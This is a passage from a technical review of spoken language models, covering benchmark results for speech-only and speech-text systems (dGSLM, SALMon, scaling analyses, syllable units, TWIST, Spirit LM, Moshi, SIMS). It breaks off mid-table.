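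dGSLM's dialogues made little sense. On a five-point scale, listeners gave them 3.70 for naturalness and 2.48 for meaning, while real calls got 4.23 and 4.21. The cascade scored 2.38 for naturalness and 2.70 for meaning, but its advantage in meaning was within the margin of error. An automatic measure separated the two systems more clearly. Given the prompt, a text model's perplexity was 606 on transcripts of dGSLM's continuations, 46 on the cascade's and 65 on the real ones. Nguyen and colleagues blamed dGSLM's fine-grained units and the small amount of training data. The Fisher calls contain about 12 million words, while text dialogue systems were trained on tens of billions.

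Later researchers worked on both problems. *Investigating the Effects of Large-Scale Pseudo-Stereo Data and Different Speech Foundation Model*, a 2024 follow-up to dGSLM, separated the speakers in ordinary single-channel recordings to get more two-channel data, and tried other encoders. *SLIDE* (2025) used GPT-4o to write the dialogue instead of learning the words from sound, and a model based on dGSLM then spoke it. Moshi also kept separate channels but added text. Dessa, in October 2026, was the first much larger conversation model to return to speech alone. These systems also differ in what they predict. As *NTPP* (2025) explains, dGSLM learns the joint probability of both speakers' channels, whereas Moshi predicts one speaker's next sound from the past of both, which suits a system that has to talk to a real person.

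### Testing the sense of sound

All of these results concern what a model produces. In *Salmon*, Maimon, Roth and Adi (2024) built the SALMon benchmark to test whether a model can also tell natural sound from unnatural sound. Like sWuggy and sBLIMP, it uses pairs, and the model should assign the higher probability to the natural recording.

Most of the tasks test consistency. Each uses two recordings of the same words. One stays the same throughout, while in the other the speaker, emotion, background noise or room echo changes partway through. Two other tasks test whether the sound matches the words. In one, a synthetic voice reads a happy or sad sentence twice, once in each tone. In the other, a sentence such as "I love the smooth sound of a piano" is accompanied by either piano music or an unrelated noise.

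The scores below include those for the speech-only model pGSLM and for two models built on text LLMs. Spirit LM Expressive adds tokens for pitch and speaking style to its speech units.

| Task | pGSLM | TWIST 7B | Spirit LM Expressive | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same speaker | 83.0 | 71.0 | 81.0 | 91.5 |
| Same emotion | 40.5 | 61.5 | 73.5 | 97.2 |
| Same background, any new noise | 66.0 | 60.5 | 64.0 | 88.7 |
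| Same room | 53.5 | 62.0 | 54.5 | 94.4 |
| Tone matches words | 55.5 | 51.5 | 52.0 | 93.3 |
| Background matches words | 53.5 | 54.5 | 59.5 | 95.8 |

The human scores come from only 20 pairs per task, but they clearly show that people find it easy to pick the more likely recording. The models detected changes of speaker reasonably well. pGSLM's score may come from the jump in pitch where the recording switches voices.

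The best scores Maimon and colleagues found on the matching tasks were 55.5 and 59.5. Scores move in half-point steps, which suggests about 200 pairs per task. With that many pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 43 and 57, so 55.5 is no evidence of any ability. The 59.5 is weak evidence because it is the highest of many results. Larger models didn't do better either, as TWIST scored 51.5 on matching tone to words with both 350 million and 7 billion parameters.

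Spirit LM Expressive was trained on a great deal of text, and it detected a change of emotion in 73.5% of pairs, so its tokens carried some information about emotion. But it did no better than chance when it had to connect the emotion with the words.

### Does the benchmark underrate the models?

Hsu, Tseng and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Fallacy of Global Token Perplexity in Spoken Language Model Evaluation* that a sudden change of voice or background raises a model's penalty only briefly. The usual score averages the penalty over the whole recording, so in tests of consistency, unrelated differences can hide the rise.

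If a six-second recording has 300 units and the penalty rises by 2 for the 25 units after a switch, the average over the whole recording rises by only 0.17. Slightly clearer pronunciation later on could cancel that out. Hsu and colleagues therefore scored just the half-second after the switch, and also tried correcting for how predictable that stretch was without the prompt. With better scoring, the best model closed 83% of the gap to human performance on the consistency tasks.

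They compared their methods with people's ratings of what the models generated. Their methods had a correlation of about 0.8 with those ratings, up from 0.64 for the usual score. The ratings also show that detecting a voice and producing it are separate skills. pGSLM's continuations got 1.76 out of 5 for keeping the same speaker, the lowest of eight models, although pGSLM had the best SALMon score for that task in 2024. It had no means of reproducing the voice. The model from *Flow-SLM* (2025), which predicts continuous vectors, got 4.21, and the one from *Llama-Mimi* (2025), which uses codec tokens, got 4.14. These two models, which both started from text LLMs, were still poor at continuing background noise, scoring around 2 out of 5.

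Models have become much more consistent since 2022. In September 2026, *StreamAlign* (Kim, Park and colleagues) reported the strongest overall consistency yet on SALMon and the spoken story tests, again with a model that starts from a text LLM.

Hsu and colleagues applied the new scoring only to consistency. It doesn't solve the problem with the matching tasks, because it depends on a moment when the two recordings diverge, and a happy and a sad reading of the same sentence differ from the first syllable. *Flow-SLM* reported that its model did better than TWIST and Spirit LM at matching tone to words but slightly worse with background noise, possibly because it had learned mainly from audiobooks. The earlier scores were so close to chance that they were easy to beat.

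### Why continuing a tone is easier than understanding it

When a model is trained to predict the next sound, copying a speaker's voice or the echo of a room improves almost every prediction, and the last half-second of audio usually contains all the information the model needs to do this. Timing in conversation is less regular, but the model can learn much of it from who has just been speaking and for how long. The link between tone and meaning helps far less often. To use it, the model has to work out what the words mean, recognise the tone, and learn from many examples how the combination affects what people say next.

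"Yeah, I'm sure", an example from Maimon and colleagues, can be sincere or sarcastic. A model that continues in the same sarcastic voice has reproduced the sound, but to show that it understood the sarcasm, it would have to reply differently than it does to the sincere version. AudioLM's first stage could do this only if the sarcasm affected the units. pGSLM had the pitch and duration it needed, which improved its predictions, but it still couldn't reliably tell which tone suited a sentence.

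Training on text doesn't solve the problem by itself, and it may encourage models to rely on the words. *DEAF* (2026) tested audio models that answer questions in text, using recordings in which the words and the sound pointed to different answers. On a scale where 100% means that a model followed the sound, Gemini 3 Flash scored 2.6% when the conflict was about emotion and 39.8% when it was about the speaker's identity, while GPT-4o-Audio scored 1.1% and 2.7%.

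Better speech-only models have not settled this question, because most of the effort since 2022 has gone into improving vocabulary, grammar and story coherence. Higuchi and colleagues note that their GSLM2, which leads the speech-only models on tests of those abilities, does not explicitly preserve prosody.

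## 2023–2024: No learning from examples and slow gains from scale

In 2020, GPT-3 showed that a large text model could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt. By 2023, speech-only models could continue a recording in the voice of a speaker absent from their training data, but no one had tested whether they could learn a classification task from prompted examples, or worked out how much larger they would have to be to match text models.

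### Four examples and a question

In *Exploring In-Context Learning of Textless Speech Language Model for Speech Classification Tasks*, Hsu, Chang and colleagues (2023) ran the first test of whether a speech language model could learn a task from examples in its prompt. They did not count continuing a speaker's voice as such learning, because they regarded it as voice cloning. They tested GSLM, the largest speech-only model with public weights, which had to learn from the examples which label belongs to which kind of recording.

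Each prompt contained four recordings with their labels, then a fifth recording without one. The tasks came from seven datasets and included recognising spoken commands in four languages, a speaker's emotion, the language spoken, and sarcasm. GSLM can't read, so the researchers replaced each label with a randomly chosen speech unit. If "happy" became unit 12 and "angry" unit 87, a prompt might look like this:

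recording, 12, recording, 87, recording, 87, recording, 12, new recording, ?

GSLM scored below 10% on all seven datasets, even though the right answer was always one of the labels in the prompt. It scored 3.9% on Arabic commands and 3.1% on emotion, where picking one of those labels at random would be right 28.0% and 41.0% of the time.

The model scored below chance mainly because only 14% to 22% of its answers, depending on the group of tasks, were labels from the prompt. Dividing its average accuracy by that share suggests that those answers were right about a quarter of the time, no better than random guessing. TWIST, which had started from a text model, showed no sign of learning from examples either.

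### What warm-up training added

The researchers then tried to teach GSLM to use examples. They kept its weights fixed and trained five extra vectors placed in front of every prompt, equal to less than 0.1% of the model's parameters. Each training task had 10,000 prompts. During training, the fifth recording was always a copy of one of the first four, so the model only had to find the match and repeat its label. In the test, the fifth recording was new.

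After the warm-up, more than 92% of GSLM's answers were labels from the prompt. Hsu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different split of training and test tasks, so some tasks have a score for both conditions. The last column shows the scores of a conventional classifier trained on the same four examples.

| Task | Random pick | Task used in warm-up | Task new to the model | Conventional classifier |
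|---|---|---|---|---|
| English commands | 25.1 | 79.6 | 48.0 | 43.8 |
| Arabic commands | 28.0 | – | 40.9 | 50.8 |
| Emotion | 41.0 | 47.6 | 47.7 | 33.7 |
| Sarcasm | 54.7 | 64.7 | 64.1 | 60.9 |

GSLM therefore learned something that carried over to new tasks. The gain was largest for English commands, but the warm-up had included commands in other languages. The gain was only seven to nine points for emotion and sarcasm, which were new types of task.

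The skill was also fragile. Hsu and colleagues had cut or padded every recording to 50 units, probably a second or two of speech. When they let the lengths vary, accuracy on Arabic commands fell from 40.9% to 23.7%, below random guessing, though the emotion score fell by only three points. The model may have relied partly on finding each label at a fixed position.

The experiment doesn't show that in-context learning requires text. GPT-3 has more than 1,000 times as many parameters as GSLM, and text models of GSLM's size are also poor at in-context learning. Training material may also matter, since written text is full of lists, glossaries and questions with answers, while audiobooks of novels rarely contain a series of labelled examples. *MiMo-Audio* later succeeded with a far larger model that had also learned from text.

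### A formula for the benefits of scale

If GSLM was simply too small, how much larger would a speech-only model have to be? Researchers had already found that the loss of text models (the average penalty per token) falls predictably with more parameters and data. Cuervo and Marxer looked for the same pattern in speech models. *Scaling Analysis of Interleaved Speech-Text Language Models* (2025) describes their work as the first scaling analysis of textless models.

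They trained more than 50 models of five sizes, from 20 million to 823 million parameters. The training data came from six public collections of English speech and a set of synthetic spoken stories, about 160,000 hours or 10.9 billion units in total. For each size, they varied the amount of training from 2 to 100 units per parameter. They then fitted this formula to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

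- L is the loss on recordings kept out of training.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of units in the training data.
- E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because speech is never fully predictable.
- A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite model, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having finite data.
- A and B set the size of these two terms, while α and β determine how quickly they shrink.

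The text values below come from an earlier study of text models.

| | E | A | B | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech units | 1.73 | 13.9 | 39.8 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Text tokens | 1.87 | 521 | 1,488 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

For the largest model and one pass through all the data, the formula gives a loss of 1.73 + 0.08 + 0.16 = 1.97. This can't be compared directly with the loss of a text model because the tokens are different, but the exponents are more informative. Halving the last term takes about 18 times as much speech (2^(1/0.24)), compared with about 7 times as much text for a text model.

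Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, and the fit suggests that developers should increase model size and data at about the same rate. For speech, halving both the model-size and data terms of the loss takes about 16 times the parameters and 18 times the data, or nearly 290 times the compute. For text, it takes about 52 times the compute.

According to the fitted values, training on the same recordings eight times helps about as much as training once on seven times as much new audio.

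### What "three orders of magnitude" means

A lower loss doesn't necessarily mean better grammar, since a model can also reduce it by predicting sounds more precisely. Cuervo and Marxer therefore compared loss with accuracy on the paired tests. As a reference, they used Pythia, a family of text models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, trained on about 300 billion tokens. In both speech and text, accuracy rose almost in a straight line as the loss fell, until it began to level off. Accuracy Q therefore also followed a power law in compute C:

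Q ∝ C^γ

The exponent γ was smaller for speech than for text on every test. The table's last column shows how much a speech model's compute would have to grow to match the relative improvement a text model gets from ten times the compute.

| Test | γ for text | γ for speech | Ratio | Speech compute to match 10× for text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar (sBLIMP) | 0.066 | 0.021 | 3.14 | about 1,400× |
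| Topic StoryCloze | 0.039 | 0.025 | 1.56 | about 36× |
| Spoken StoryCloze | 0.046 | 0.017 | 2.7 | about 500× |

Suppose a text model and a speech model both score 60% on grammar. Ten times the compute multiplies the text model's score by 10^0.066, or 1.16, which raises it to about 70%. It multiplies the speech model's score by 10^0.021, or 1.05, which raises it to 63%. For the speech model to reach 70%, its compute must grow by a factor x where x^0.021 = 10^0.066, which gives x = 10^3.14, or about 1,400.

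"Up to three orders of magnitude" compares growth rates, so it doesn't mean that speech models always need 1,000 times as much compute as text models. If a text model's compute doubles, a speech model's compute must grow about ninefold to keep up, and a hundredfold increase for text requires a nearly two-million-fold increase for speech. Cuervo and Marxer don't make this clear when they say that speech models will need up to three orders of magnitude more compute for equivalent performance.

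Their best speech model scored 61.3 on grammar, while the largest Pythia model scored 80.0. By the same power law, closing that gap would take about 300,000 times the speech model's compute, or around 10,000 times what Pythia used. Extrapolating this far is very rough, and Cuervo and Marxer give three reasons to consider the estimate optimistic: accuracy levels off near its ceiling, the loss curve may flatten at larger scales, and Pythia was not trained in the most efficient way, so the best text models probably improve even faster.

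The forecast may also be too pessimistic. The power law measures accuracy from zero, although guessing already gives 50%, and a different baseline would change the ratio. More importantly, the forecast assumes that methods stay the same. Higuchi and colleagues later narrowed the gap mainly by changing the units and how the model combines them.

### Stories that fit in the window

Training material could also change the results. An audiobook plot develops over many pages, but Cuervo and Marxer's models could take in only about a dozen sentences at a time, so a cause and its effect would rarely appear together. The researchers therefore used text-to-speech to make 72,000 hours of speech from TinyStories, a synthetic collection of short, simple stories written to teach small models common sense.

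Regardless of model size, models trained only on these stories did better on both story tests than models trained on the same number of units from audiobooks. The advantage remained when the researchers re-recorded the tests with several other voices, to check that it didn't come from using the same synthetic voice for the training stories and the tests.

With the stories included, their best model scored 78.0 on Topic StoryCloze. A speech-only model with 7 billion parameters, from the developers of Spirit LM, had scored 72.9 despite using more compute. The new model was trained only on audio, but much of that audio was synthetic text read aloud by a machine, so its score doesn't clearly show what a model can learn from natural speech.

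*Slamming* (Maimon, Elmakies and Adi, 2025) reported Topic StoryCloze results far above Cuervo and Marxer's forecast, using a model that could be trained in a day on a single graphics processor. The training used weights from a text model, synthetic stories and extra training on preferred continuations, so these results don't show that a speech-only model could beat the forecast by as much. In one comparison, the synthetic stories raised the Topic StoryCloze score from 71.1 to 78.0 but left the grammar score at about 56.5.

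### From text to speech in steps

Scaling laws describe how slowly speech models improve, but not why. Three explanations are common: speech units represent sounds instead of meanings, they form much longer sequences than text, and they vary with the speaker's voice and delivery. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to separate these causes in *Why Do Speech Language Models Fail to Generate Semantically Coherent Outputs?* They converted the same 50,000 hours of audiobooks into six forms, ranging from ordinary text to HuBERT units, and trained a separate 1.1-billion-parameter model on each form from scratch until it stopped improving.

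The word "see" shows how the forms differ. As text, it is one token or three letters. As phones, the individual sounds of speech, it is S and "ee". The next form repeats each phone for as long as it lasts, at 50 tokens a second, so an S of 0.12 seconds and a vowel of 0.18 seconds become six copies of S and nine of "ee". In the last form, the word is fifteen HuBERT units, which can differ each time someone says it.

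Wang and colleagues also had each model continue a set of short prompts. They transcribed the continuations where necessary and measured their perplexity with a text model. The last column shows this perplexity, and lower is better.

| Form | Tokens per second | sWuggy | sBLIMP | Topic StoryCloze | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, pieces of words | 4.5 | 85.1 | 74.9 | 73.6 | 51 |
| Text, single characters | 14.5 | 85.6 | 73.3 | 66.0 | 55 |
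| Phones, merged into larger pieces | 4.0 | 85.0 | 75.0 | 70.9 | 59 |
| Single phones | 10.0 | 85.8 | 74.5 | 66.6 | 69 |
| Phones repeated for their duration | 50 | 85.5 | 66.2 | 58.3 | 130 |
| HuBERT units | 50 | 50.8 | 57.3 | 52.9 | 313 |

Replacing letters with phones made little difference. A model can apparently learn words and grammar about as well from either, so the fact that speech units represent sounds isn't a serious obstacle in itself. Repeating the phones left vocabulary scores intact but lowered grammar and story scores by about eight points each. Switching to HuBERT units then lowered grammar scores by another nine points and reduced word recognition almost to chance.

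Wang and colleagues attribute the last drop to prosody, accent and other variation in how people speak, which gives each word an enormous number of possible unit sequences. They examined each layer's predictions and found that models recognised words in the earliest layers when the tokens were pieces of words, and in later layers when the phones were repeated. They argue that a model can't build grammar and meaning without a stable vocabulary.

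However, the sWuggy score of 50.8 is suspiciously low. GSLM scored 64.8 with a much smaller model and about an eighth of the speech, and other speech-only models have scored around 70. Wang and colleagues used 2,048 groups and kept all the repeats, while GSLM used fewer groups and merged repeats, so their choice of units probably explains some of the drop. The last step also changes several things at once, because their phones came from transcripts aligned with the recordings and so were nearly free of errors, while HuBERT units also reflect clustering mistakes and the influence of neighbouring sounds.

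Still, the result agrees with the 2020 experiment by Nguyen and colleagues described earlier, in which accurate labels helped more than shorter sequences. It also fits a smaller test on Wang and colleagues' project page, *SLM evolving*, in which marking where each word ends changed the HuBERT model's scores by less than a point.

### Why merging units fails

Length looked like the easier of the two main obstacles to fix, because text tokenizers routinely shorten their input by merging letters that often occur together. Cuervo and Marxer merged HuBERT units in the same way, with a vocabulary of 5,000, and shortened their data from 10.9 to 6.3 billion tokens. The loss still fell with more compute, but for reasons they couldn't explain, accuracy on the tests improved more slowly than before, and on Spoken StoryCloze it didn't seem to improve at all.

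In Wang and colleagues' experiments, merging phones into longer pieces raised the Topic StoryCloze score from 66.6 to 70.9. Merging may have helped because a given word is nearly always the same sequence of phones, so it tends to produce the same pieces every time. The HuBERT units for a word vary, so merging them probably gives the model many different pieces for the same word.

In theory, the size of the units a model predicts shouldn't matter. If "York" always follows "New", a perfect model gives it a probability of one, so merging the two words into a single token saves nothing (Kamper, 2026, *On the information rate of phones, syllables and words*). Size does matter for real models, which are limited. Kamper trained small models on different units, built from phones taken from transcripts, and measured how many bits they needed to encode a second of speech. Single phones took 29.6 bits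 and words took 28.1, but adding 5,000 common word combinations raised the figure to 29.3. Using words instead of phones therefore saved only about 5% when the labels had no errors. Units derived from real audio occur much more often than phones and are less consistent, so replacing them with larger units may save more.

### Units the size of a syllable

Researchers therefore looked for larger pieces in the sound itself. In *SyllableLM*, Baade, Peng and Harwath (2024) used HuBERT's training task to find syllables. They moved a one-second gap along each recording and measured how well HuBERT predicted the hidden sound. Once the start of a syllable is audible, the rest is much easier to predict, so a sudden change in accuracy suggests a boundary. They then trained an encoder to give every moment within a segment roughly the same vector, and clustered the segments into units, all without transcripts.

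The researchers trained 90-million-parameter models on 55,000 hours of audiobooks, varying only the form of the data. The last row shows what the same model could learn from syllables taken from transcripts.

| Units | Per second | sWuggy | sBLIMP | Topic StoryCloze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT units, repeats removed | 19.5 | 69.7 | 55.5 | 69.0 |
| HuBERT units, merged as in text | 9.8 | 61.8 | 54.5 | 56.2 |
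| Syllable-like, 2,000 types | 8.3 | 72.2 | 62.4 | 71.4 |
| Syllable-like, 8,000 types | 6.25 | 72.1 | 62.9 | 70.2 |
| Syllable-like, 16,000 types | 5.0 | 67.6 | 63.2 | 69.0 |
| Syllables from transcripts | 5.0 | 79.5 | 69.3 | 76.6 |

Grammar scores improved most. At 6.25 units a second, the model closed about half the gap between HuBERT units and syllables from transcripts, and it scored higher than the largest TWIST model, which has 13 billion parameters. The story score rose by only about a point. Some of the improvement may come from the change of encoder, since the syllable-like units were based on data2vec 2.0.

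The coarsest units were worse for recognising words. Baade and colleagues suspect that the sWuggy recordings, which contain a single word each, become too short at only five units a second. Another likely problem is that larger units require a larger vocabulary, so each one appears less often in training.

*Scaling Spoken Language Models with Syllabic Speech Tokenization* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025) measured how the benefits of syllable units depend on the amount of data. It tested Sylber, another type of syllable unit, in models that started from text models. With only 960 hours of speech, the larger model scored between 51 and 55 on Topic StoryCloze with Sylber units, compared with 65 with HuBERT units. With all the data, including synthetic stories, the two types of unit were about equal on this test, and Sylber led by roughly four points on grammar. Training with Sylber took 3 hours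 instead of 8.5 because it used about a fifth as many tokens.

Lee and colleagues conclude that syllable units can match or surpass HuBERT units, but this applies only to the paired tests. When the models generated speech, the perplexity of the transcripts was about twice as high with syllables, at 183 compared with 86 for the larger model. The two systems used different decoders, so the syllable model's speech may have been harder to transcribe even if its choice of words was no worse.

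*ZeroSyl* (Visser, Malan and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test for speech-only models. It locates syllable boundaries without any further training, because the vectors inside an existing encoder, WavLM, get longer and shorter in step with the syllables. The paper compares these syllables with SpidR, a type of fine-grained unit, at 600, 6,000 and 60,000 hours of speech. With more data, the grammar scores of the fine-grained units levelled off, while those of the syllables kept rising steeply. The fine-grained units stayed ahead on vocabulary, and the two were about equal on Topic StoryCloze at 60,000 hours.

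Larger units can help a speech model learn grammar faster, but they lose phonetic detail that helps it tell words apart. In Cuervo and Marxer's study, grammar was where speech models improved most slowly relative to text models. According to Visser and colleagues, AudioLM's grammar score of 64.7 from 2022 was still the best for a speech-only model in early 2026.

Baade and colleagues also suspect that their units lose tone of voice, and capturing it was one of the original reasons for learning from sound. They suggest combining coarse units with fine ones. Most developers of large systems had by then turned to text instead. Lee and colleagues note that practically all speech language models trained on millions of hours either started from a text model or included text in their training.

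## 2023–2025: Adding text to speech models

Developers turned to text mainly because there is so much more of it than recorded speech. Zeng, Du and colleagues (2024) note in *Scaling Speech-Text Pre-training with Synthetic Interleaved Data* that the public web collection FineWeb has about 15 trillion tokens, while VoxPopuli, a large public speech collection, has 400,000 hours of recordings. At a reading pace of 3.32 text tokens a second, those recordings contain just under 5 billion text tokens, or about one three-thousandth of FineWeb.

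Recorded speech also covers fewer subjects than text. In *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs*, Cuervo, Seto and colleagues (2025) sorted text and speech collections into 64 subject areas. The text was spread widely across them, while the speech was concentrated in a few.

Speech-only models do poorly on factual questions. *Moshi* (Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues, 2024) reports that GSLM got 4% right and AudioLM 7% on Llama Questions, a set of spoken general-knowledge questions. Text models can already answer many of these questions, so developers built on them, giving up the original aim of serving unwritten languages.

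### Starting with a text model's weights

TWIST is the simplest way to do this. Hassid and colleagues took a trained text model and replaced its text tokens, and the vectors learned for them, with speech units that started with random vectors. They kept the rest of the network and continued training on 150,000 hours of speech, with no further text.

This might not help, because a text token is often a whole word, while a speech unit is a fragment of a sound. To test it, Hassid and colleagues trained pairs of models that differed only in their starting weights. The sWuggy scores below are higher than most because they cover only words that occur in LibriSpeech.

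| Parameters | Starting weights | sWuggy | sBLIMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | Random | 79.4 | 54.8 |
| 350 million | Text model | 81.4 | 56.2 |
| 1.3 billion | Random | 81.9 | 56.5 |
| 1.3 billion | Text model | 82.5 | 57.0 |

Starting from text weights also reduced the data and training time needed. With a tenth of the speech, TWIST models performed about as well as randomly initialised models trained on all of it, or better. The 350-million-parameter version reached the same loss as its randomly initialised counterpart in about a quarter of the training steps. Not all earlier training helps, since weights from ImageGPT, an image-generation model, gave worse results than random ones.

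However, the advantage in the table is much smaller for the larger model, and little of the text model's knowledge seems to carry over. Hassid and colleagues saw no major transfer of semantic knowledge. In Défossez and colleagues' comparison, the 7-billion-parameter TWIST answered only 0.5% of Llama Questions correctly, fewer than GSLM, although it had started from the text model LLaMA. LLaMA's weights held many facts, but TWIST's training never linked particular runs of units to words such as "France".

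### Mixing spoken and written words

Spirit LM's training supplies that link. Its developers started with the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, kept its text vocabulary, and added speech units. About a third of the training material was text, a third was speech, and a third switched between the two within a sentence. The sentence "the cat sat on the mat", for example, could become:

the cat → units 3, 7, …, 200 → the mat

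The units in the middle encode a recording of "sat on", and a special token marks each switch. To predict "the mat", the model has to recognise the spoken words and combine them with what it knows about written English. The switches fall in different places each time, so any word may appear as text or speech. This method requires recordings whose transcripts give the time of each word, and the developers had 111,000 hours of them.

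*Spirit LM* compares several ways of training the same network on 100 billion tokens. The last column shows scores on MMLU, a written multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%.

| Training | sWuggy | sBLIMP | Topic StoryCloze | Spoken StoryCloze | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, then speech | 69.5 | 58.0 | 72.9 | 54.8 | 27.2 |
| Llama 2, then recordings paired with full transcripts | 69.8 | 57.6 | 74.9 | 54.6 | 34.4 |
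| Random weights, then Spirit LM's mixture | 69.9 | 58.8 | 81.8 | 58.0 | 25.8 |
| Llama 2, then Spirit LM's mixture | 69.0 | 58.3 | 82.9 | 61.0 | 36.9 |

The mixture raised the story scores by ten and six points compared with training on speech alone, but barely changed the vocabulary and grammar scores. Pairing recordings with full transcripts helped much less, even though it also shows which sounds match which words. With a full transcript, the model only has to convert a sentence between speech and text, whereas with interleaving it has to use the meaning of what came before the switch to continue the sentence.

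More surprisingly, the model did nearly as well on the easier story test without Llama 2's weights (third row), so most of that gain came from the text and interleaved data. The weights mattered more for general knowledge, since the randomly initialised model did no better than guessing on MMLU. They also mattered for learning new tasks from examples.

The model in the first row is the 7-billion-parameter system that Cuervo and Marxer's best model beat on Topic StoryCloze. It started from Llama 2, so it was not strictly speech-only.

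The Spirit LM paper also compared the model's internal vectors for spoken and written versions of the same words. The vectors grew more alike from the second layer to the twentieth, while a model trained without interleaving did not show this pattern. This is good evidence that interleaving lets the model process speech with some of the same internal computations it uses for text.

### Making the mixed data from text

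Spirit LM's score on Topic StoryCloze kept rising as its developers added aligned recordings, but such recordings are scarce. Zeng and colleagues avoided the problem by making interleaved data from ordinary web text. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to convert written words into speech tokens without producing any audio. They then replaced stretches of about ten words, totaling 30% of each document, with speech tokens.

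Skipping the audio made this fast. One graphics processor could produce 25,000 tokens a second, enough for more than half an hour of speech at 12.5 tokens per second. Zeng and colleagues made 600 billion tokens of interleaved data, two thirds of it English and the rest Chinese. The data had flaws. When they turned some of the English tokens into sound, a speech recogniser got 11.6% of the words wrong, compared with 3.2% on a standard set of sentences.

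The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter text model on the interleaved data, along with text, 700,000 hours of natural speech, and transcribed recordings. They then varied the amount of interleaved data. The model answered spoken questions aloud without generating text first.

| Interleaved tokens | Topic StoryCloze | Llama Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
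| 100 billion | 80.9 | 37.0 | 11.7 |
| 200 billion | 82.1 | 44.0 | 18.7 |
| 600 billion | 82.9 | 50.7 | 26.5 |

The models with less interleaved data also trained for less time, but this can hardly explain the jump from 2.3% to 37.0%. The first model had a text model's weights, a lot of text and speech, and recordings with transcripts, yet it could answer almost no questions aloud. The story test is a poor measure of this difference, because even the first model scored 72.8.

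Zeng and colleagues removed all the untranscribed natural speech from the training data in a smaller version of the experiment, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The score on Llama Questions fell only from 18.3 to 17.7, and the score on Topic StoryCloze rose slightly. The model learned what it needed for these tests from written documents in which some of the words had been converted into speech tokens. Its tokenizer had also learned from transcripts.

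Zeng and colleagues report raising the best average score on three sets of spoken questions from 13% to 31%. The 13% appears to be for a version of Moshi that does not write text as it speaks. The full version of Moshi averages 37%, and Zeng and colleagues' model averages 45% when it answers in writing.

### Writing the words while speaking them

Moshi, from the research lab Kyutai, always generates text and speech together. For every 80 milliseconds of sound, it first predicts a text token for its own speech and then the eight codec tokens that produce the sound, so the text can guide the choice of sounds. Défossez and colleagues call this method Inner Monologue. Speech needs fewer text tokens than there are 80-millisecond steps, so the model fills about 65% of the text positions with a padding token.

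Moshi receives the other speaker's voice as another eight codec tokens per step instead of transcribing it, so it can respond to the speaker's tone and doesn't have to wait for a speech recogniser. The text stream adds only one token to the 16 that each step already requires. In practice, Moshi responds in about 200 milliseconds.

Moshi's developers first trained a 7-billion-parameter text model, Helium, on 2.1 trillion tokens. They then continued training it on 7 million hours of audio, transcribed with the speech recogniser Whisper, and used text-only batches half the time to preserve what it had learned from text. Later stages trained it for conversation. The table shows the percentage of questions it answered correctly.

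| Model | Web Questions | Llama Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi without Inner Monologue | 9.2 | 21.0 | 7.3 |
| Moshi without the text-only batches | 23.2 | 61.3 | 18.3 |
| Moshi | 26.6 | 62.3 | 22.8 |
| Helium, reading the questions | 32.3 | 75.0 | 56.4 |

Adding one text token per step roughly tripled the scores. Zeng and colleagues' model also did better with text, scoring 64.7% on Llama Questions when it wrote its answers and 50.7% when it only spoke. In both cases, the model apparently contained more knowledge than it could express directly in sound.

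Adding text also fixed the main weakness of dGSLM, whose dialogues had realistic timing but made little sense. Défossez and colleagues had Moshi continue telephone calls from the same Fisher collection and used a text model to measure the perplexity of the transcripts. The perplexity was 79 for Moshi, 60 for the real calls and 196 for the best dGSLM result in their comparison. At the temperature that produced this score, Moshi's timing was also close to that of real callers. It had 4.5 seconds of gaps and 4.1 seconds of overlap per minute, while real callers had 4.2 and 3.3 seconds. At lower temperatures, the transcripts became more predictable than real speech, but the pauses and gaps grew too long.

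### How to spend compute once text is included

Cuervo and Marxer had forecast very slow progress for speech-only models. *Scaling Analysis of Interleaved Speech-Text Language Models* (Maimon, Hassid and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the same holds for models that also learn from text. The researchers trained several dozen interleaved models, most of them starting from Qwen2.5, a family of text models with versions from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They fixed the compute, so larger models trained on fewer tokens. With 2 × 10²⁰ operations, the best model had 7 billion parameters and trained on 4.2 billion tokens. Under Cuervo and Marxer's formula, the best model for the same budget would have only 463 million parameters and train on 72 billion tokens. The gap in speech tokens is even larger, because only 50% to 60% of the interleaved model's tokens were speech.

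There are two likely reasons for this. A text model has already learned much of what extra training tokens would teach, so their value falls off sooner. A larger text model is also a better starting point, an advantage that random weights don't offer. The text model's quality mattered as well as its size, and the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 led to a better speech model than some text models more than three times as large.

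These budgets leave out the compute used to train the text model. At roughly six operations per parameter per token, training Helium took about 9 × 10²² operations, more than 400 times the budget in this example. Maimon and colleagues reasonably ignore this compute, since anyone can download such models for free. But most of the learning had already happened in text, so their result doesn't mean that learning language from speech takes less compute than Cuervo and Marxer thought.

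They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model, SIMS, on 15 billion tokens. It scored 88.3 on Topic StoryCloze and 66.7 on the harder Spoken StoryCloze, compared with 82.9 and 61.0 for Spirit LM, which had trained on 100 billion tokens. Part of this lead came from SIMS having trained on synthetic stories in the same voice as the tests. When the researchers re-recorded the tests with four other voices, its score on Spoken StoryCloze fell to 60.3. Spirit LM scored 62.8 on that version, though with weights that had trained for longer than those in the original comparison. SIMS still used less than a tenth of Spirit LM's compute, so the evidence that it is more efficient is stronger than the evidence that it scores higher.

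Grammar hardly benefited. SIMS scored 59.8 on sBLIMP, below the 63.7 of a 300-million-parameter SyllableLM.

### Which abilities text improves

Most comparisons between speech-only and speech-text models also involve different units, data and sizes. Moshi is a useful exception, because its developers trained it in several ways. Higuchi and colleagues list its scores under three kinds of training, each with 7 billion parameters and 7 million hours of speech:

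| Moshi's training | sWuggy | sBLIMP | Topic StoryCloze | Spoken StoryCloze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
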